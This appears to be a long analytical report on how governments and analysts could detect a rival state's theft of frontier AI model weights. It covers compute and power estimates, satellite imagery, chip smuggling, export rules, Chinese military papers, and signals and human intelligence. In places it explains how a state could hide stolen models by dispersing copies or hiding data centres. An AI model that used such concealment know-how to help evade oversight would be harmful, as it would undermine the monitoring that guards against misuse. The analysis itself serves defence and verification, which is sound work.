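Developers keep the sizes of their best models secret, so this estimate assumes a hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, for a total of 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them would be just enough to hold the model. Working memory for conversations in progress brings the total to perhaps 32 chips, or four standard servers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, one copy of the model would draw about 42 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, and a thousand copies would draw about 42 megawatts.

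Newer chips have more memory, so the same copy needs fewer of them.

| Chip | Memory | Chips for one copy | Power for one copy | Power for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 42 kW | 42 MW |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 19 | 25 kW | 25 MW |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 9 | 18 kW | 18 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 20 | 30 kW | 30 MW |

These rough figures assume that each copy needs the 2.56 terabytes of memory that the 32 H100s provide, that an H200 draws as much power as an H100, and that a B300 draws 2 kilowatts including its share of the server's power. The Ascend figure of 1.5 kilowatts is the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives for one Chinese data centre, divided by the estimated 113,000 chips there. Cooling would add to the electricity use. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the memory, chips and power each copy needs,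 with some loss of quality.

A single copy can also work on many tasks at once. The eight agents in the Taiwan intrusion probably would not have used one copy's full capacity, so a state could equip a hacking unit with a few racks in an existing server room.

### What satellites can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what a state can check without the other side's permission. Satellite photographs can show special cooling equipment and the delivery of computers. Infrared images, which the paper calls particularly promising, can show heat even if the building is disguised. A determined state could still hide the data centre underground or pump its heat into a large body of water.

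Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less show the individual fans on a cooling unit. Analysts use the type, size and number of units to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and from that how much power its computers can use.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye ruled out the presence of powerful AI chips there. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around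 the fans, which indicate movement, suggested that the site was running. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

The photographs could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye relied on estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated the total at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

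A thousand copies of the imaginary model would need about 20,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s. The uncertainty in the estimate for Horinger is seven times as large, so the estimate would not change if Huawei started or stopped running a thousand copies there.

Analysts might notice a new 30-megawatt building, but they could not tell from its roof whether the chips inside ran a stolen model, an open-weight model or a shopping site's recommendations. Each copy of a model runs on its own, so a state could also spread a thousand copies over a hundred towns, with ten copies and about 420 kilowatts in each. Heat from a site that small is hard to distinguish from the heat of nearby offices and workshops.

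Training is harder to spread across sites, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but even this is becoming easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and it favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods. Its main methods are meant for thousands of chips running for months, and most of them require the other state to admit inspectors or accept devices on its machines, which a state that has stolen a model is unlikely to do.

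### What power data can show

Electricity use is a more direct measure of computing than the size of a data centre's roof. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating it from grid data, which a foreign government would probably have to steal, or from devices that measure activity on the grid. If analysts know how much energy a data centre receives and how efficient its chips are, they can estimate how many calculations it performs. Wasil and colleagues say such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They also note that a state can keep a data centre's electricity off the public grid by building it inside a power plant.

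A site drawing 42 megawatts would be a large new customer for a local grid, and a spy with access to the grid operator's records could probably find it, but a 42-kilowatt load would be too small to notice in the electricity bill of a university or barracks.

It is also hard to tell from power use what the chips are doing. Training a model and using it to answer questions can draw power differently, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could defeat attempts to classify work this way. Even a correct classification would not identify whose model the chips were running.

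### Following the chips

Few companies make advanced AI chips, and customs offices record many of the shipments. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022, so investigators have had plenty of practice looking for those that get there anyway.

One method compares the importing country's trade records with the exporting country's. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a far larger gap for Taiwan, with China recording 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does.

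Much of the Taiwanese gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's data as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues instead point to the price in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers. Their company, SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind such estimates, outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

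Customs totals are useless for finding a single copy of a model. In 2025, 32 H100s cost about $1 million, based on prices in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted chips probably reach Chinese users through universities, among other routes. One university laboratory could own enough chips to run a copy.

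The Megaspeed case suggests that even suppliers can lose track of chips, though their records ought to be more precise. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the 50,000 did go missing and were no better than H100s, they could run more than 1,500 copies of the imaginary model.

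Combining shipping records with figures on electricity capacity can work better than using one kind of record. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Grunewald says would need more than 100 megawatts. Thailand's data centres have a combined capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. An investigator who saw only the shipping papers would have missed how unusual the delivery was.

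Governments can also trace payments, for instance by having banks report unusual purchases. Buyers try to avoid detection by using shell companies and middlemen. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

In future, chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Scher and Thiergart point out that the chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place. Tracking also wouldn't cover chips already sold without it, or Huawei's chips.

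None of this helps much if the thief uses chips it bought legally. The United States has allowed sales of the H200 to China since December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived, enough to run about 2,000 copies of the imaginary model. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That limit would cover even a single copy of the model stored at one byte per weight, but at half a byte the model would fit on 13 H100s, which the treaty would allow.

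### When a model seems too good for its computers

Analysts can also start with the model. If a rival releases one that is better than its known computers could have trained, analysts are missing information, and stolen weights are one possible explanation.

To make the argument, analysts need to estimate how long the training should have taken:

training time ≈ 6 × N × D / (chips × speed × utilisation)

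N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the developer achieves.

If the rival's model uses all of its 2 trillion weights for every token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, training took 4.8 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second, so at 35% utilisation a site like Horinger would need about six and a half months. Cottier and Bye's confidence interval gives a range from under four months to more than fourteen. If the model is a mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its weights for each token, the central estimate falls to 20 days. Analysts who don't know the model's design could easily infer a mismatch by mistake.

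The same calculation can test a cover story, since a thief would presumably claim to have trained the model at home. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were as good as the Ascend 910C, they could have processed 20 trillion tokens in about 100 days, even with every weight used for every token, so the hardware alone gives no reason to doubt Meituan's claim.

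A real mismatch would still have at least four explanations besides theft.

The rival may have hidden chips. At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 1.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis estimates would power more than a million H100s, about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Published weights offer some independent evidence about a developer's chips, because they can still contain traces of the random numbers that training began with. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered such traces from six models that four Chinese developers had released since April 2026. The traces matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, while the companies' earlier models matched an older generation. This shows which hardware created the starting weights, and it supports but does not prove the suspicion that the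 same hardware did the training. A stolen American model should carry traces of its American developer's hardware, but that hardware might also be Nvidia chips.

Rented computers abroad could also fill the gap. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented foreign computing at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. These estimates are loose. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says the amount rented is unknown, because cloud companies do not publish it or, as far as its author knows, report it to the US government. Chips made in China add less to the uncertainty than one might expect. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala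 and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Better algorithms would let a developer do more with the chips it has. Scher and colleagues say that the abilities of models trained with a given amount of computing rise rapidly as methods and data improve. An analyst who judges a new Chinese model by last year's methods will therefore overestimate the computing it needed. Developers publish only some of their improvements.

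Distillation is the fourth explanation. The new model learns from answers that another company's chips have already produced, which saves computing, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

With this much computing unaccounted for, a surprisingly good Chinese model is weak evidence of stolen weights. Such a model would be stronger evidence if it came from a country with few chips, no large computing rentals abroad and no record of distillation. This method cannot detect a stolen model that a state keeps secret, because analysts have no surprising model to explain.

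### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to 2009, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. A new BIS rule largely closes this gap for big customers.

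According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked data centres that share work. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this second requirement if monthly reports are filed.

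A limit of twelve million units is high for someone who only wants to run a model. A January rule from BIS (2026) puts the H200 below 21,000 units, so a data centre could rent out at least 571 H200s to Chinese customers without reaching the limit. That is enough to run 30 copies of the imaginary model, but a large training run needs far more.

As a result, Chinese developers will probably train more at home and answer customers' questions from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also reports, based on the firm's data, that the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. But rented computing will not disappear. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

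Defenders will probably learn more about the computing that stays in legal channels. Licence applications give officials a reason to ask who the customer is and how much computing it rents, and the monthly reports should show where exempt chips go. If those records are good, analysts can count some of the rented chips they now have to estimate, and a mismatch will be stronger evidence than it is today. They will see less of any computing that moves to China, because a cloud company in Malaysia may answer an American investigator's questions but a data centre in Inner Mongolia will not. Some customers will also hide behind new shell companies, which would make the count look complete when it isn't.

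The rule should have little direct effect on a rival's ability to run a stolen model. A cautious state would not put one on rented foreign machines, where the owner or a court might gain access to it, and already has enough chips at home to run many copies. The rule also removes an export-control category for model weights that Washington created in January 2025 and never enforced, but this category would not have stopped theft, since thieves don't apply for export licences. The rule may have a larger effect on the motive for theft, because if a rival can no longer rent enough chips to train a frontier model, stealing one that runs on a few dozen chips becomes more attractive.

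## What do papers, patents, tenders and job advertisements reveal?

Overhead images of a data centre show little about what its chips are doing, but the people who use them sometimes write about their work. Researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish papers and apply for patents, and the PLA advertises for suppliers. From these documents, analysts have learned that Chinese military researchers trained models on answers from American ones and adapted an American model whose weights they had. Analysts have not found a stolen frontier model this way, but if the PLA has one, it probably doesn't let the people who work with it publish.

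### How analysts make an open-source study

An open-source study usually has five steps.

1. Choose the institutions. Analysts start with military universities, defence companies and the civilian laboratories that work with them, because a search for everything Chinese researchers write about AI would return far too much.
2. Collect the documents in the original language. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A model also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.
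3. Work out who is military. An author may give only a unit number. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, whose unit numbers begin with 96. Both could be right.
4. Record which model the authors name and what they did with it. They may have changed its weights, trained another model on its answers, or only mentioned it.
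5. Check the finding against a second source. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence for Recorded Future, used the annual report of TRS, a Chinese software company. TRS lists two PLA universities among the customers for its intelligence-analysis model, which it built on a DeepSeek model. This supports other evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek, but Haver warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

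Analysts can easily mistake a mention of a model for evidence of its use. In September 2024 an institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on a system that summarises intelligence. According to Haver, the application mentions ChatGPT, Llama, Claude, Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. Google DeepMind described the last three in papers but never released them. The applicants were probably just listing well-known models, but an analyst who assumed they had every model they mentioned would take the list as evidence of theft.

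Cheung's 2026 study has a similar problem. It cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case in which hiding a model's origins was an explicit goal. But the paper's title and Cheung's note describe a way to slip a tampered model past the checks in federated learning, in which many computers train one model together. That is sabotage rather than disguising a copied or distilled model. Three of Cheung's other notes seem to have been mixed up with one another. For example, the note for a claim about distilling Claude gives the title of a paper on prompt injection in military command systems. The papers may well support Cheung's claims, but a reader who wants to check has to work out which paper belongs to which claim.

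### American models in Chinese military papers

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked those papers and found about two dozen more military cases.

In one of these cases, researchers from Unit 96941 wanted a model to summarise computer code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries, then used these to train a small Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The researchers probably sent OpenAI only ordinary code and saved the sensitive code for their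 own model, since keeping such code away from outside models was the reason for training it. Reuters, however, writes that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies text for social media monitoring. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so they probably gained access in a way the company forbids.

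Both accounts are fairly credible, because the researchers had little reason to invent a dependence on American models while their government promotes self-reliance. But both describe distillation, for which the researchers needed only the models' text answers, so the papers are not evidence that anyone had the weights.

A paper on distillation may not involve a foreign model. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to run on drones, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that the original was American. Distilling one's own model is ordinary engineering, so some of the 80 documents may not show illicit acquisition. Cheung compares OpenAI's current policies with a 2024 paper that used the company's InstructGPT, but the researchers could only have broken the rules that existed when they did the work.

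### ChatBIT and a leaked model

The ChatBIT case is closer to weight theft, because the model's makers had the weights of the model they started from. Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (November 2024) that six researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. Meta's licence forbids military use, but the company had little means of enforcing it.

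Published accounts do not make clear which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 came out that July. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mentions Llama 2 but gives the training data and research paper of the first Llama.

The difference matters because anyone could download Llama 2, while Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers it had approved. Someone leaked the first Llama within weeks, and this appears to be the Meta leak that RAND counts among its precedents. If ChatBIT began as the first Llama, its makers may have used the leaked copy. If they did, ChatBIT would be the closest public example of a military institute working with weights that the developer had not meant it to have. They may instead have applied to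 Meta for access, or used Llama 2.

ChatBIT may not have been much use. The researchers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on measures of how closely a model's wording matches reference answers, but a model fine-tuned on military dialogues should have an advantage on military questions. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and Fortune (2024) noted that it was unclear whether anyone was using it.

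### What military buyers ask for

A tender shows what a buyer wanted on a certain date. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents on a PLA procurement site over six months in which buyers asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks, and more ambitious uses were largely still pilots.

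Other counts are quite different. Haver found over 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement records by late May 2025, but some of these referred to the same documents. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study. The counts do not contradict one another, because the studies covered different records and periods, but none of them measures how many systems are in use.

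Even the wording of a tender can mislead. In August 2024 a research institute of China's state shipbuilder asked for software with a feedback function based on an "OpenAI interface". Haver concluded the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. But many other companies, including DeepSeek, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the institute may only have wanted a standard connection. Haver was more cautious about the wider set of records. Out of hundreds of likely references to generative AI, Haver classed only three projects as likely purchases for intelligence work and another fifteen as plausible but unconfirmed.

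Many of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The tenders do not show whether a supplier delivered anything that worked. Reuters, for instance, could not find out whether anyone had supplied the AI-powered robot dogs that the PLA requested in November 2024.

Researchers can exaggerate as well. A team at Xi'an Technological University claimed that its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that it said would have taken human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. An analyst would want to know what "assessed" meant and whether any officer had used the results.

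Comparing different kinds of documents can help. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claimed to rely only on Chinese hardware. But Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked academics in the previous two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and only 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The contractors' claims could still be true, since patents often describe older equipment, but those claims alone would have given the wrong impression.

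### How old is the news?

Chinese academic and military journals take one to two years to publish research, according to Cheung's 2026 study. Outsiders can then take months to find a paper and understand its importance.

| Model | Release | Chinese document | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | Paper, 2025 | July 2026 |
| Llama 13B, if it was the first version | February 2023 | Paper, June 2024 | November 2024 |
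| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Paper, 2025 | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | First tender, February 2025 | June 2025 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were both obsolete by the time Reuters reported on them. Cheung therefore treats the papers as evidence of the military's minimum capabilities. If a rival stole a model today, its researchers might not publish anything about it until 2028, even with their superiors' permission.

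Tenders can appear much sooner, as the DeepSeek example shows. But a military that wants help with a stolen model cannot name it in a public advertisement, as it can with DeepSeek.

### What hiring and staff movements could show

Job advertisements can also appear early, because a laboratory has to hire people before it can produce results. They can reveal useful details such as who owns an institution. Haver used a campus recruitment notice as evidence that a weapons research academy belonged to Norinco, a large state-owned arms company.

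Job advertisements may also show what kind of work a laboratory is planning. To train a large model from scratch, a laboratory needs people who can prepare enormous datasets and keep thousands of chips working together. If it already has a finished model, it needs people to fine-tune it and run it efficiently. A laboratory that suddenly hires many people to fine-tune and run models, but none to train them from scratch, has probably obtained a model from elsewhere. That model is usually an open-weight one such as DeepSeek's, so the advertisements alone are no reason to suspect theft.

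Analysts can follow staff movements through the names on research papers. A 2025 study from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, traced the education and careers of more than 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left. An update to this research, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), found that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The 80 researchers with any American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, the highest of any group in the study, and most now work in China.

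Researchers' career histories give analysts something to compare with a suspicious result. If a Chinese laboratory uses a method that resembles an American one, it may have learned it from a researcher who returned from abroad. If nobody there has worked abroad, the laboratory may still have invented the method itself, since most of DeepSeek's authors were trained in China. Because a researcher can remember a training method but not a trillion weights, staff movements are better at explaining how a laboratory trains its models than how it got a copy of someone else's.

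Repeated studies could also show a sudden change of direction, such as when several specialists in running large models move to the same military institute, or a productive team stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to warn Stalin about a possible bomb. He was right, but silence is less unusual in AI now than it was in physics then, because companies often keep their best methods secret to stay ahead of competitors.

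Travel is also becoming a less useful sign of secret work. In September 2026 CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that new Chinese rules had widened officials' powers to restrict foreign travel by certain groups, including specialists and managers at technology companies. If a researcher stops attending foreign conferences, analysts will find it harder to tell whether they have joined a secret project or just can't get permission to leave.

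### What would suggest stolen weights?

None of these studies reports clear evidence of stolen frontier weights, but some findings would justify a closer look.

| Finding | Why it could suggest theft | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A paper contains correct, unpublished details of a model's architecture | The weights reveal the sizes of the model's parts | A good guess, a talkative employee or measurements through black-box access |
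| Researchers report a closed model's activations, or say they fine-tuned it on their own machines | Both require the weights | A mislabelled open-weight model or invented results |
| A laboratory makes a large advance with no visible earlier experiments | It may have started from someone else's finished model | Secret research, new staff, distillation or slow publication |
| A buyer wants software adapted to a model unlike any published one | The buyer may have that model's file | The buyer's own unreleased model |

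Research that requires access to a closed model's weights would be the best evidence that they had been stolen. If a paper reported the activations at layer 40 of an unreleased Claude model, those numbers could not have come from an ordinary user account. Anthropic could check them against its own copy of the model.

Correct architectural details are weaker evidence. Suppose an informed outsider has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of four details, such as the number of layers. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all four right is one in 625, so analysts who read thousands of papers should expect some lucky guesses. Developers also follow similar conventions, and Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could measure one architectural detail through black-box access. A pointless quirk, such as a layer left in by mistake, would be much harder to explain innocently.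 The useless code for Windows 2000 helped expose APT31's copied exploit for the same reason.

An advance without earlier experiments is the weakest of these signs. A laboratory normally tries an idea on small models, publishes some partial results and gradually scales up, but outsiders may see none of this if the work is secret. Distillation can also let a laboratory skip several steps, as US agencies say the six companies in their September advisory did.

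A rival could plant misleading evidence. PLA researchers have warned that competitors could use generative AI to produce fake technical documents, and Haver points out that Chinese counter-intelligence could do the same to the West. A false paper about a stolen model might send a developer looking for a leak that never happened, or convince it that the rival had stolen only an old model when it had a newer one. Analysts should be more suspicious of a single sensational paper than of a dull series of tenders, contracts and later papers that fit together, because the series takes more work to fake.

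### China is closing some of these sources

Several important Chinese databases became harder to use from abroad in 2023. investingLive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported restrictions on foreign access to patents, procurement documents, academic journals and company records. The academic database CNKI limited foreign access after a regulator accused it of exposing sensitive information about major projects and technological trends, according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why*.

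Company records help trace who owns a military supplier. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that Qichacha, a corporate database, had begun asking users for a Chinese phone number. American government reports had relied on Qichacha, so their readers could no longer easily check the evidence.

Government websites are hard to reach too. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. Only about 10% explicitly blocked foreign visitors, and most of the other failures seemed to come from poor network connections, so a page that won't open has not necessarily been hidden on purpose. But Brussee also found Chinese official sources that treat open-source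 intelligence as a security risk, because foreigners can work out secrets by combining harmless facts.

The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks had helped to prompt the restrictions, and mentioned CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Probasco and colleagues work. Analysts who publish a discovery can therefore lose the source they used to make it. The 9,000 tenders are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. This may protect their methods, but readers have to trust the quotations.

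The sources will probably not disappear altogether. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued that the Chinese state still has to inform many of its own people to govern, and that underground services sell access to CNKI. The PLA also needs to reach suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. Probasco and colleagues think this partly explains why the PLA published surprisingly specific tenders in 2023 and 2024, just as other sources were closing. Analysts can keep copies of what they find in case the originals vanish, as Haver did with many web pages.

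China may next restrict overseas access to the models themselves. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials had discussed this with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If China stops its developers from publishing their best models' weights, outsiders will have no legal way to compare those weights with a stolen model's.

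## What can intercepts and human sources add, and who can collect them?

A government can still try to read a rival's messages or talk to the people who work for it when the rival publishes nothing. An intercepted email or an informant can reveal what photographs of a data centre can't, such as an order to hide where a model came from. There is no public example involving stolen frontier weights. The best-documented comparison is VENONA, an American codebreaking programme that uncovered Soviet spying on the atomic bomb years after the spies had sent their reports.

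### What a message or an informant can establish

| Finding | What it could establish | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A checksum that matches one of the developer's files | The rival has that exact version | Somebody copied the checksum without the file |
| A file named after an American model | The rival has something connected with that model | The file holds the model's answers, or an open-weight version |
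| An order to hide a model's origin | Managers know that the origin would embarrass them | Distillation, or a broken licence |
| A list of users | Which organisations have access | Many of them may never log in |
| A reported result | What somebody tried to do with the model | The author wanted to impress a superior |
| A plan | What the rival intends | Plans change |

The checksum is the most useful of these. It is a hash of a whole file, and people compare checksums to confirm that a copy arrived intact. A thief who has just moved several terabytes has good reason to do so. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, and two different files almost never share one by accident.

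Developers usually store a large model as many separate files, each with its own checksum. If the original has 200 files and an intercepted list of checksums matches all 200, the thief probably has the whole model. If only 140 match, the thief may have an incomplete copy that does not run. A list with no matches proves little, because the thief may have fine-tuned the model or saved it in another format before making the list.

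An order to hide a model's origin does not necessarily mean that its weights were stolen. A company that distilled Claude would want to remove Claude's name from the training data, and a company that ignored an open-weight licence would also have something to hide. The order points to theft only if it also mentions the weight files or how the company obtained them.

### Intercepts and informants compared

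| | Signals intelligence | Human intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Messages and files on networks that the agency can reach | Whatever one person has seen or heard, even on a closed network |
| Delay | Minutes if the agency can read the message; years, or forever, if it cannot | Often years to find a source, though a volunteer may come forward at any time |
| Reliability | Exact words, often without their context | Context and answers to further questions, but also faulty memory and personal motives |
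| Deception | A rival that knows about the interception can send false messages | The source may invent things or secretly work for the rival |

Data about a stolen model on a closed network is hard to intercept, so an engineer who works with the model may be the only source. The engineer could explain what a codename means, whether the copy runs properly and who complains about it. An intercepted file is far better for details such as a list of 200 checksums, which a person wouldn't remember.

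Human sources can also reveal work that needs little hardware. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden AI research. A state with a stolen model would not let foreign inspectors interview its staff, so the remaining human sources would be whistleblowers, defectors and recruited agents.

### VENONA found the spies years later

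The US Army began the Venona programme on 1 February 1943, according to the NSA's *Venona Story* (2019). The Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet telegrams since 1939, but nobody had studied them. Soviet clerks encrypted each message by using a codebook to turn words and phrases into numbers, then adding random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver had.

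Nobody can break this system if the clerks use each page only once, but the Soviet manufacturer apparently issued some pages more than once. Suppose two coded messages, A and B, both had the same random numbers, R, added to them. Subtracting one from the other gives:

(A + R) − (B + R) = A − B

The random numbers disappear, and codebreakers can look for patterns in what remains. They then have to work out what the codebook's numbers mean.

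| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1944–45 | Soviet intelligence officers in the United States report to Moscow on the atomic programme |
| 20 December 1946 | Meredith Gardner, an Army analyst, reads part of a 1944 message that lists leading atomic scientists |
| August or September 1947 | The Army tells the FBI about its success |
| Summer 1949 | Investigators identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy |
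| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1950 | The FBI identifies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg |
| 1953 | The CIA receives its first official briefing on VENONA |
| 1 October 1980 | The programme ends |
| July 1995 | The US government publishes the first translations |

The 1946 breakthrough showed that Moscow had the scientists' names, but not that it had their designs. By the time investigators identified Fuchs, his information was more than four years old and the first Soviet bomb was almost ready. With a stolen AI model, a delay that long would probably span several generations of models.

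The codebreakers could read 49% of the messages that the New York office of the KGB, the main Soviet spy service, sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. The difference came mostly from how often the Soviets had reused pages of cipher keys. If analysts find no readable message about a stolen model, that could likewise be because the rival encrypted its messages carefully.

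Secrecy caused further delay, as the Army waited about eight months after Gardner's discovery to tell the FBI, which could investigate the spies. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the government could not prosecute Theodore Hall, another atomic spy. It had too little evidence against him apart from the decrypted messages, which it did not want to reveal in open court.

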